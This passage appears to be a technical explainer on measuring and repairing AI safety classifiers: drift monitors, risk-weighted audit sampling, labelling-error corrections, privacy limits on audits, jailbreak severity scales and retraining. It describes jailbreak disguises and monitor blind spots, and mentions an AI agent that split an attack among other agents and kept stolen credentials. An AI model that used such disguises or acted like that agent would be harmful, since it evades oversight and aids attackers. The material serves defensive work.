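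| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement with the judge rose in every case, but agreement with the human labels fell in two. The judge agrees with the human labels on only 92 to 93% of items, and RCV moves the classifier towards the judge's answers, including the wrong ones. WildGuard had been trained on part of WildGuardMix, which may be why it agreed so closely with the human labels before the corrections. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that any single judge has biases and suggest using several.

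The extra false flags could also be a serious problem at scale. A 7-point increase, like Beaver's on the first dataset, would mean about 700,000 more wrongly flagged exchanges a day on the invented service.

### Ten campaigns and a hundred repairs

To test the alarm, Sandoval and Topcu held back ten categories of harm, such as fraud and violence, when they trained the probes. They then simulated attack campaigns by adding items from one category at a time to ordinary WildGuardMix traffic going through Llama Guard 3. The share of added items rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran ten random versions of each campaign, and the monitor detected all 100, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 420 added items had arrived. The monitor also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without a campaign.

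A KS test on the classifier's ordinary scores did about as well. It also detected all 100, slightly later (at a median share of 13.4%) but with no false alarms. ATC raised an alarm on all 90 unchanged streams, because 7.3% of their items were low-confidence, compared with 6.1% in the calibration data. So these tests give little reason to prefer RCV for detection alone. Its advantage is that its probes can also correct verdicts, and the deployer can refit the probes with few resources.

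In a separate run of 100 campaigns, the loop repaired 79 within the label budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600. When Sandoval and Topcu let the audits continue until the data ran out, 87 succeeded.

"Repaired" means only that the new probes passed the acceptance test. Recall rose in 44 of the 79 repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. The test's recall figures have a standard error of 3 to 7 points and its tolerance is 5 points, so chance probably decided a fair number of outcomes. Three campaigns that passed within the budget failed in the larger run, which drew different items.

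The one fine-tuning experiment has the same difficulty. Sandoval and Topcu chose a campaign that had failed all thirteen audits and fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 480 labelled items. The model's own recall rose by 6.3 points, and with a refitted probe it met the standard in all five training runs. But the original classifier with a refitted probe also passed when they checked it on 2,820 items instead of 300. They say the experiment doesn't establish that fine-tuning was necessary.

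### Rare misuse and stale probes

On the invented service, an attack share of 11.5% would be 1.15 million exchanges a day, over a thousand times its total violations. A much smaller attack could be hard to detect, even though a large service has far more data than a 19,000-item test. Suppose 10% of the service's passes, about a million a day, normally fall below the monitor's 95% mark. That count would vary by about 950 through chance alone. If half the violators adopted a new disguise and every disguised exchange fell below the mark, the count would rise by only 500 a day. That increase would take about a month to stand out, even if nothing else in the traffic changed.

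At that volume, the tested settings would also produce around 80 false alarms a day, and stricter limits would delay detection further.

The repair loop also depends on violations being common. One of the acceptance tests had 47 violations among its 300 items. If the invented service audited random samples of 300 exchanges, about one audit in 33 would contain a violation, so the service would need another way to find the violations it was missing.

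Sandoval and Topcu say that their campaigns were simulated and that live drift is untested. They also say that "attack" refers only to the added categories, and that nobody in the experiments was trying to fool the probes. An attacker who gets feedback might find disguises that the classifier passes and the probes rate as safe.

Repeated campaigns weakened the monitor even without such an attacker. After each accepted repair, the loop adds the campaign to the reference traffic it treats as normal. Of five sequences of campaigns, three ended with a repair that failed and two with a campaign that never set off the alarm. In those two sequences, earlier campaigns by then made up 54% and 43% of the reference traffic. There was no audit without an alarm, so Sandoval and Topcu couldn't confirm whether the undetected campaigns were harmless.

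The probes can also become unreliable. When Shire and Kim tested frozen probes, checking how well they ranked prompts caught only about 2% of the cases in which a model update had doubled or halved the false-positive rate. Chatbot updates affect RCV less because its probes use the safety classifier's internal state, but retraining the classifier changes that state, so the deployer has to refit the probes. New traffic can also spoil their calibration even if the classifier stays the same. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that calibration is only an assumption between refits. The loop refits the probes only after an alarm, and the alarm depends on them, so a change that makes them overconfident can also prevent a refit. Refitting on a schedule, with labels collected regardless of alarms, would limit how long the probes could stay overconfident.

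Finally, RCV needs access to the classifier's internal state. A company that runs its own classifier has this access, but a customer who uses one through an outside service usually gets a score at most. When Sandoval and Topcu gave the probes only the score, the share of Llama Guard 3's misses that they caught fell from 70% to 22% on one dataset and from 35% to 10% on the other. Many of the missed violations had confident "safe" scores, which is also why averaging the classifier's own confidence is a poor way to estimate recall.

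## Measuring missed content by sampling and labelling live traffic

Measuring a classifier's recall requires finding the violations it passed with confidence, so a person or a stronger model has to label some of the passed traffic. On the invented service, only 50 of the 9.95 million exchanges passed each day are violations.

### Why a random audit finds almost nothing

Suppose reviewers label a random sample of 10,000 exchanges that the classifier passed. At 95% recall, they would find 0.05 misses on average, and about 19 in 20 such audits would find none. If recall fell to 80%, the average would rise to 0.2, but about four in five audits would still find none.

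An audit that finds no misses is also weak evidence that the classifier catches most violations. If reviewers label 10,000 passed exchanges and find no violations, up to 0.03% of passed exchanges could still be violations at 95% confidence, or about 3,000 a day. With 950 correct flags a day, that would mean a recall of only 24%. To find about 100 misses, enough to estimate their number to within about 20%, reviewers would have to label 20 million exchanges, or two days' traffic.

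Random audits work well when misses are common. If one passed item in 100 violated the policy, labelling a random sample of 10,000 passed items would turn up about 100 misses.

### Drawing risky items more often

An audit finds more violations if it draws risky items more often than others. The sample then contains too many violations, so the operator has to correct for how likely each item was to be drawn. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that the image-sharing platform Pinterest runs every day. It gives each item a weight:

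weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ε is a small positive number. The chance p of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

Here is an invented platform with four posts and 1,000 views. Two posts violate the policy and account for 20% of views. (ε is left out to keep the numbers simple.)

| Post | Views | Violates? | Risk score | Weight | Chance per draw (p) |
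|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | No | 0.1 | 60 | 30% |
| B | 200 | No | 0.2 | 40 | 20% |
| C | 100 | Yes | 0.8 | 80 | 40% |
| D | 100 | Yes | 0.2 | 20 | 10% |

Half of all draws pick a violating post, so the raw share would overstate prevalence by a factor of 2.5. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which two statisticians published in 1943, corrects this by dividing each draw by its chance:

estimated violating views = (1/m) × Σ zᵢ/pᵢ

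Here m is the number of draws, and zᵢ is the post's views if it violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A draw of C counts as 100/0.4 = 250 violating views and a draw of D as 100/0.1 = 1,000. Their average contribution is 0.4 × 250 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 200, which is the true number. To get prevalence, Pinterest divides by an estimate of total views made in the same way:

estimated prevalence = Σ(zᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(xᵢ/pᵢ)

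where xᵢ is the post's views whether or not it violates the policy. If ten draws happen to pick A three times, B twice, C four times and D once, this gives 2,000/10,000, or 20%.

The interval depends on how much the individual draws disagree with that estimate. With eᵢ = (zᵢ − estimated prevalence × xᵢ)/pᵢ,

standard error ≈ √(Σ(eᵢ − ē)² / (m(m − 1))) / estimated total views

where ē is the average of the eᵢ. For these ten draws the 95% interval is 20% plus or minus 24 points, which is useless, and the single draw of D accounts for nearly half of the variance. With 1,000 draws in the same proportions, it would be plus or minus 2.3 points.

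The method works only if every item has some chance of selection. If D had a weight of zero, the estimate would average 100 violating views instead of 200, and more draws would not correct it. The sample would not reveal the error either, because D would never appear in it. Pinterest therefore adds ε to the score. It also assigns a typical score, such as the day's median, to new items that have not been scored yet.

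The estimate can be unbiased even when the risk score is inaccurate. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at separating violations from harmless items. The estimate's average error stayed under 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became 63% wider because the sample contained fewer violations.

Relying too heavily on the score can also make the estimate less precise. Raising the scores to the fourth power before weighting produced a sample in which a fifth of the items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores. This happened because a violation with a low score was very unlikely to be selected, but changed the estimate greatly when it was.

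The same thing happens on the invented service. Suppose a second model ranks the passed exchanges by risk, and the riskiest 100,000 contain 40 of the 50 misses. Reviewers label 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the remaining 9.85 million. On average they find two misses in the risky group, each representing 20. In the other group, they find a miss in only about one audit in 200, but that miss represents 1,970. The estimate is unbiased, since it averages 50 over many audits, but nearly every audit gives around 40 and the rare exception gives around 2,000.

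This audit is good at counting misses to which the second model gives a high risk score. It is worse than a random audit at ruling out misses with low scores, because even if 5,000 labelled low-risk exchanges contain no misses, there could still be about 5,900 misses a day. It helps to use a risk score from a model unlike the classifier, because similar models probably also give low scores to exchanges the classifier missed.

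### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has run its system daily for over a year across several policy areas. It measures prevalence as a share of views, so a violating post with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

Each day's sample comes from a stream of up to tens of millions of items. To avoid storing them all, the program gives each item a key of −ln(U)/weight, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the items with the smallest keys. A larger weight makes a small key more likely. The estimator above allows the same item to be picked more than once. This method does not, but Dobi and colleagues found that the two kinds of sampling give similar results at this scale. In production, weighting by risk gave samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as weighting by views alone.

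A language model that can process images then labels the sample. It receives each item with an expert-reviewed policy description, and returns a verdict, a short reason and a confidence level. Before using a model to measure a new policy area, Pinterest tests it on items labelled by policy experts and compares its prevalence figure with one based on majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically repeats the test on new expert labels.

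Pinterest reports that the model makes labelling about 15 times faster and over 10 times cheaper than human review, at comparable quality. Its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' in relative terms. But individual models differed a lot. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below a single trained reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. If the reviewer's recall was 85%, for example, switching from Gemini to Claude would mean finding about a fifth fewer real violations. A majority vote of three models came closer to the human reviewer than most of the models did alone.

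Pinterest can also use one sample to estimate prevalence separately for each country and each part of the site, because it records how many of each sampled item's views came from each. The intervals around these estimates are wider, since fewer of the sampled violations were viewed in any one country.

For alerts, Pinterest averages the estimates over seven days and compares one week with another. The smallest relative change that this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting, in a test at the 5% level, is roughly

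0.76 × half-width of the daily interval / usual prevalence

If the daily estimate is 0.1% plus or minus 0.008%, the alert threshold for a weekly change is about 6%. Pinterest gives typical thresholds of 5 to 6.5% for three policy areas, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. The system notifies the person on call when a weekly change exceeds the threshold for its policy area.

With the 6% figure as its alert limit, the monitor catches a true 6% change in prevalence only half the time, not 80%, because the measured change is equally likely to be above or below 6%. In exchange, the chance of a false alarm in one comparison is about 0.5% instead of 5%. Both figures assume that daily errors are unrelated, which Dobi and colleagues call a best case.

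Pinterest also found that, in many policy areas, daily changes in measured prevalence come more from how the labeller interprets borderline items and from shifts in the topics people post about than from sampling error. Labelling more items doesn't reduce either of these effects. After an alert, Pinterest therefore relabels the same items and sends those that affect the estimate most to experts before it accepts that prevalence has changed.

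An alert limit of 5 to 6.5% requires at least 500 to 900 violating items in each day's sample, but the hypothetical service has only 50 misses a day. It could still use Pinterest's method, but it would have to pool many weeks of labels or detect only much larger changes.

### When labelling errors outnumber violations

If the labeller makes mistakes, the reported prevalence is

reported prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

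where θ is the true prevalence, r is the labeller's recall and f is its false-positive rate. Take a true prevalence of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The labeller finds real violations in 0.09% of items and wrongly marks almost another 0.1%, so it reports about 0.19%. The figure is 90% too high even though the labeller is right about 99.9% of harmless items.

The false positives also make changes in prevalence look smaller. If the true prevalence doubled to 0.2%, the reported figure would rise by only 47%, from 0.19% to 0.28%. With this labeller, the reported figure is too high when true prevalence is below about 1% and too low above that. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts to keep false positives down, as long as recall stays acceptable.

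An operator that knows the labeller's error rates can solve the formula for θ. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected prevalence = (reported prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Here that is (0.19% − 0.1%)/(90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the operator has to estimate r and f from a validation set, and errors in those estimates carry over:

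variance ≈ (V(reported) + θ² × V(r) + (1 − θ)² × V(f)) / (r − f)²

V stands for the variance of each estimate. Suppose the labeller marks 0.19% of 50,000 randomly chosen items as violating. Its recall was estimated from 200 violating items and its false-positive rate from 10,000 harmless ones, of which it mislabelled 10. The corrected estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.18%. Uncertainty about the false-positive rate accounts for 72% of the variance, and uncertainty about recall for almost none. With 100,000 harmless validation items, the interval would narrow to about 0.05% to 0.15%.

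The uncorrected figure has an interval of 0.15% to 0.23%, which looks more precise and excludes the true value.

Validation items also have to come from the traffic being measured. If the labeller makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts, error rates from a convenient set of old examples will be wrong for a measure based on views. Pinterest draws its validation items from the daily sample and reweights them in the same way. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, but switches to the corrected one when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the reported prevalence, or when the difference between model and human labels approaches the alert limit.

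The correction is unworkable for passed traffic on the invented service. Only 0.0005% of passed exchanges are violations, so a labeller with a 0.1% false-positive rate would report about 10,000 misses a day, of which 45 would be real. Without the correction, the classifier's estimated recall would be under 9%. The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a very small error in the false-positive rate would change the result by more than the 45 real misses.

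A better approach is for experts to recheck everything the model labels as violating, which is feasible because most items are harmless. Pinterest's system processes over a million items a day. With that capacity, the invented service could label all 51,000 flags, the riskiest 100,000 passed exchanges and 590,000 of the rest. Experts would recheck about 1,600 of these, which would take 27 hours at a minute each. If they found 40 misses in the risky group and none in the rest, the service could be 95% confident that it had missed at most about 90 violations that day, so its recall was at least 91%.

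That calculation assumes the labelling model detects every violation. Rechecking its positive labels removes false positives but doesn't find the violations it missed, and its recall on violations disguised in new ways may be far below 90%. So experts also need to read some of the items the model labelled harmless.

### Prevalence after enforcement and recall

Pinterest measures what people saw after the platform had taken its enforcement measures. For a platform, this may well matter more than recall, but the two can move separately. If the classifier blocks every flagged item before anyone sees it, violations are rare and all items get equal views, then

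prevalence after enforcement ≈ attempted prevalence × (1 − recall)

A prevalence of 0.05% could mean that 1% of uploads violate the policy and the classifier catches 95% of them, or that 0.1% violate it and the classifier catches half. A rise in prevalence may come from more attempts or from lower recall. To distinguish these cases, the operator needs to know how many violations the classifier blocked, but blocked posts with no views never enter Pinterest's sample.

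Prevalence and recall also differ because some posts get far more views than others. Suppose a classifier misses 100 posts, of which 99 get 10 views each and one gets 10,000. If a change to the recommendation system stops that one post from spreading, violating views fall by about 90% while recall stays the same. A post that the classifier flags after an hour counts as caught, but its views during that hour still count as violating. Prevalence also falls when moderators remove posts that users reported, even if the classifier never flagged them.

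### Testing labelled errors as they arrive

Labels from an audit usually arrive a few at a time, and an operator will want to check for a decline as they come in. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, introduced a test for this. It starts with an upper limit on the error rate from the original labelled test. After release, each new label updates a lower limit on the current error rate, calculated so that the operator can look at it after every label without raising the overall chance of a false alarm. The alarm goes off when

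lower limit on current error rate > upper limit on original error rate + tolerance

The tolerance is how much decline the operator will accept. In this test, unlike in the score comparisons described earlier, a change in traffic is not grounds for an alarm if the error rate stays the same. Amoukou and colleagues later replaced the labels with predicted errors.

The betting method can be used to estimate how many labels such a test needs. Suppose the invented service had a miss rate of 5% and tolerates up to 10%. The monitor starts with an imaginary dollar. For each labelled violation, it doubles its money if the classifier missed the violation and multiplies it by 0.89 if the classifier caught it. This bet is fair at a miss rate of 10%. If the true rate has risen to 20%, the monitor typically reaches $20 after about 67 labelled violations.

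The 67 violations have to be found regardless of whether the classifier flagged them. A random sample would need about 670,000 exchanges to contain that many. A risk-weighted sample needs fewer labels, but each bet then has to use the same reweighting as the estimator. Large weights require smaller bets, since one heavily weighted result could otherwise wipe out the monitor's wealth.

### Where labels for misuse classifiers come from

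AI companies can't rely on ordinary reviewers to recognise a disguised step in a weapons project. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes combining automated systems with human review after release. Companies also learn what their classifiers missed from people they pay to find such content and from investigations of real attackers. These sources of evidence support quite different conclusions.

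| Source | What it can estimate | What it only discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier run later on stored traffic | Number of misses that it recognises, if it covers all passed traffic or a sample with known chances | Nothing about violations that both classifiers miss |
| Bug bounty | Effort that skilled people need to get past the safeguards | Particular bypasses, with no indication of how often misusers use them |
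| Threat intelligence | At most, a minimum number of misuse campaigns | Methods, accounts and stolen credentials in actual use |

Using a stronger classifier comes closest to estimating recall. The operator calculates what share of the violations found by the stronger classifier the live classifier also flagged. This works if the live classifier is equally likely to flag the violations that the stronger one finds and the ones it misses. Disguised violations break that condition. Suppose 900 of 1,000 violations are plain and 100 are disguised. The live classifier flags 95% of the plain ones and 5% of the disguised ones, so its recall is 86%. If the stronger classifier finds 80% of the plain ones and 2% of the disguised ones, the estimate is about 95%. It is too high because it includes only 2 of the 100 disguised violations.

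A bounty hunter who gets past a classifier proves that a bypass exists, but that bypass could account for most of the content the classifier misses or none of it. A company's own tests have the same limit. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam. It built new ways to detect such spam, but the finding didn't show how much of it people would send.

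Threat intelligence shows what real attackers do. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Nobody can calculate the classifiers' recall from this report, because investigators don't know how many similar operations they missed.

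When a bounty or an investigation reveals a way of disguising harmful content, the operator can use it to improve the estimate by raising the risk score of every exchange that resembles the disguise, so that more of them are drawn for labelling. Reweighting the labels to correct for this oversampling keeps the estimate unbiased, and after enough labels the operator knows roughly how common the disguise is.

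### What privacy rules leave available for labelling

Reviewers can audit passed traffic only if it has been stored. Many businesses have used AI models under zero data retention, where the AI company doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results under these agreements. It may also keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. Reviewers with access only to flagged conversations could measure precision but not recall.

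Reviewers can also miss misuse spread over several requests, because each exchange may look harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and immediately discarding it isn't enough. Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days' data retention with Fable 5. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the company expected the policy to be unpopular, and customers did object.

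Reviewers also have only thirty days to label the data, because Anthropic then deletes it unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If the policy changes a year later, reviewers can relabel the flagged content but not the unflagged content that was deleted. Pinterest, by contrast, periodically relabels past samples under new policies to keep its figures comparable.

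Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026, keeps the 30-day retention period but moves prompts and responses to cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, scans them from time to time for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't receive the underlying data.

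The resulting record, called a "Safety Case", covers one flagged incident and contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec. It is unrelated to the structured argument that engineers call a safety case. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi lists contents such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, with seven days to respond on Anthropic's own platform.

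It isn't entirely clear what the team can read. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's documentation, that the safety data is stored in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Perhaps customers are meant to look up the flagged IDs in their own logs.

This arrangement allows much better detection than deleting everything immediately, and banks and hospitals have good reasons not to let outsiders read their data. But the reports customers send back cover only flagged traffic, so they help measure precision but not how much the monitor misses. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read a sample of the traffic the monitor passed, and Anthropic doesn't use the data to train classifiers. The system also doesn't cover some traffic, including uploaded files, batch results and sessions of Anthropic's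 managed agents.

Customers with readable logs could do the audit themselves. Each customer could draw a risk-weighted sample of its passed traffic, have its own cleared staff label it, and send Anthropic an estimated number of misses and a standard error. Because the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator needs only sums, Anthropic could add up the totals without seeing any prompts. It could check that different customers' staff apply the policy consistently by sending them all the same few hundred invented exchanges with known labels. The work would be tedious and mostly benefit others, so Anthropic would probably have to pay customers for it or make it a condition of access.

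Metz reports that OpenAI is running an early trial of private inference, a stricter form of privacy that would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its systems process them. Under private inference, OpenAI couldn't draw a readable sample at any stage, so only the customer could provide human labels for passed traffic.

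## Repairing and retesting a classifier after an alarm

Suppose the invented service audits the traffic its classifier passed, and its estimate of missed violations rises from 50 a day to 200. About 1,000 exchanges a day still violate the policy, so recall seems to have fallen from 95% to 80%. Before choosing a repair, the operator has to find out whether the fall is real and what caused it. Retraining takes longer than checking a log, and it won't help if the log is faulty.

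### Ruling out a fault

The operator can start with a quick check by rerunning the frozen test list through every route to the chatbot. If the score has dropped on one route, that route may be bypassing the classifier. If it has dropped on all of them, somebody has probably changed the classifier, the threshold or the model whose activations the classifier reuses. The operator should also compare the number of exchanges answered with the number of valid scores, because an exchange that never got a score looks like a miss in an audit.

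If scores on the frozen list have not changed, the next step is to check the labels. The current labeller relabels a few hundred items from before the alarm. If it now finds violations among items previously labelled harmless, the extra misses may come from a new version of the labeller or a rewritten policy.

A technical fault can lead to real harm. In its 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers went down and the model answered harmful queries, it would treat that period as somewhat similar to, but worse than, one in which a universal jailbreak was available. After fixing such a fault, the operator still has to review the traffic from the outage.

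### Finding the assumption that failed

If the classifier's detection rate has really fallen, reviewers label more of the traffic where the extra misses occur, such as one language or one group of accounts. They should also label similar-looking harmless exchanges, because a repaired classifier is most likely to block those by mistake. Before training on these examples, the operator should set aside the most recent ones for the retest.

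The pattern of the misses usually suggests which assumption failed. If many of them are disguised in a way that the test didn't include, the test items no longer resemble real violations. If reviewers keep disagreeing about whether the misses are violations, the policy is probably unclear. If misses have risen only because people attempt more violations, recall hasn't changed and retraining may be the wrong response.

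Suppose 200 of the invented service's 1,000 daily violations now use a new disguise. The classifier flags 40 of those (20%) and still flags 760 of the other 800 (95%), so it catches 800 of the 1,000 violations, a recall of 80%.

### Grading a reported jailbreak

Many alarms come from an outsider who reports a jailbreak, and the company has to decide how urgent it is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four things:

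- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many distinct offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because no fix is possible soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another that is still open. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

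Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have received a high grade. The same jailbreak would get a zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a grade is hard to interpret without its date.

The bypass that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5 shows how much can depend on the grade. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that US officials heard the bypass had apparently given researchers information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix it and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for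 everyone from 12 June to 1 July.

Anthropic's own tests then found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The bypass had also produced one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, which every other model Anthropic tried could reproduce. Users therefore lost the model for 19 days over a jailbreak that would presumably rate near the bottom of the draft scale, with a capability gain of about zero. However, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it published the scale after the incident.

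Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many AI companies. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that these companies listen to jailbreak reports but dispute how severe the problems are, set repair timelines on their own and don't guarantee any action.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has drafted a common scale, as Kumari reports in *Explained*. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale closely resembles Anthropic's but scores each of the four components from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

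Both scales compare a jailbreak with whatever else attackers can use. This creates an awkward incentive, because two companies with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model and grade their own jailbreaks zero. If the classifier lets through a request it should have blocked under the policy, that miss counts against recall however little the attacker gained. The grade is a reasonable guide to how fast to respond, but the operator should record the miss whatever the grade.

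### Choosing a response

Anthropic's 2025 report lists what affects the choice of response: whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, what the fix would take, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. The main options differ in roughly these ways:

| Response | Speed | Cost to legitimate users | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Minutes to hours | More harmless requests flagged on many subjects | Both error rates at the new threshold, on items that nobody used to choose it |
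| Retrain the classifier | Hours to build and often days to deploy; weeks to months for a new design | Often more false flags on subjects close to the new examples | New and old kinds of violation, harmless look-alikes, the threshold and the monitor's limits |
| Restrict access to some users or routes | Hours to days | Some people lose the service or have to prove who they are | Whether the restriction works everywhere, and whether misusers have moved |
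| Withdraw the feature | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses it | Whether it is really off; the whole safety case before it returns |

These made-up error rates illustrate how lowering the threshold might affect the invented service. The pattern is typical of a disguise that gets low scores.

| Threshold | Plain violations flagged | Disguised violations flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | False flags per day |
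|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 (current) | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.5% | 49,995 |
| 0.40 | 98% | 35% | 85.4% | 1.5% | 149,985 |
| 0.20 | 99% | 60% | 91.2% | 5% | 499,950 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 80% | 95.6% | 15% | 1,499,850 |

To get recall back above 95% this way, the service would have to flag about 1.5 million harmless exchanges a day. Even the step to 0.40 adds about 1,850 false flags for each extra violation caught.

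Suppose a retrained classifier flags 95% of plain violations and 90% of disguised ones, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Its overall recall is 94%, and it adds only about 70 false flags for each extra violation caught. If retraining and deployment take three days, using a threshold of 0.40 in the meantime would stop about 160 violations and flag 300,000 harmless exchanges. That could be worth it for a weapons classifier but surely not for a spam classifier. The response to a flag also matters, since sending a request to a slightly weaker model annoys people less than refusing it.

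A narrow restriction can sometimes work better than either. If the disguise works only in uploaded files, and 1% of exchanges include an upload, turning off uploads would stop all 160 disguised requests that the classifier misses each day, but would disrupt about 100,000 exchanges. The restriction would work until misusers found a version of the disguise that doesn't need uploads.

Temporary measures also tend to last a while. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It released a narrower classifier in August, after rewriting the rules and consulting experts. Speaking about a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users may see more false positives while the company refines its classifiers against new threats.

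### How fast retraining can go

Anthropic's 2025 report gives some idea of how quickly a classifier can be repaired. The company split its red-team data by date and used language models to write new training examples as variations on the earlier jailbreaks. Retraining on these examples cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days more. Most of the delay in repairs therefore comes from noticing the problem and deploying the fix, rather than from computing time. This may be why Anthropic later found that fixes for privately reported jailbreaks took longer than it had hoped.

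The false positive rate on advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, and Anthropic thought that training on more harmless biology would probably correct this. One increase of a fifth is tolerable, but five such increases would take the rate from 17.9% to about 45%.

Anthropic expects some new attacks to get around this kind of retraining entirely. It would need new defences against those attacks, and it expects these to take weeks to months.

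### A classifier that updates itself

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates most of these steps. Since April 2026, the system has maintained a commercial safety classifier from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Sangfor's customers, such as banks, use the 1.7-billion-parameter classifier to screen requests to their AI models and the models' answers.

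Sangfor's security team learns about new jailbreaks from customers, its own red-teaming, research papers and online forums. It learns about new kinds of harmful content mostly from customers, such as a bank reporting that the classifier let through requests for help with gambling. The system also searches for unfamiliar content. It measures the average distance from each exchange's embedding to its 10 nearest training examples, and keeps the exchange if that distance is greater than the same measure for 99% of the training examples. It then groups similar exchanges and sends any group of 30 or more to the team, which decides whether the group is a new harm, a harmless change or noise. On the invented service, this limit would keep about 100,000 exchanges a day even if traffic looked exactly like the training data, so a group of 30 disguised violations might be hard to pick out.

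An update starts from a written description and at least 30 confirmed examples. For a new jailbreak, language models work out the pattern of the disguise and apply it to a stock of harmful and harmless requests. For a new kind of harm, the models write harmful requests of that kind and harmless ones on the same subject, so that the classifier can't just learn to block the subject. This produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless.

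The system then runs the deployed classifier on each example eight times. It keeps every example the classifier gets wrong or is uncertain about, and a smaller share of the easy ones. It trains a new classifier from scratch on these and everything kept from earlier rounds. The new version qualifies for release if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. If the new version falls short, the system trains it further or generates new data. After a second failure, the system hands the threat to people.

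A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. That doesn't include the time before anyone notices the threat.

These are F1 scores on the six new threats that Ming and colleagues tested. The middle column gives the best of eight publicly available classifiers, which had up to 9 billion parameters and received no updates.

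| New threat | Sangfor before updates | Best static classifier | Sangfor after six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 93.4 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 27.1 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 88.8 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 84.2 | 98.2 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 78.4 | 97.0 |

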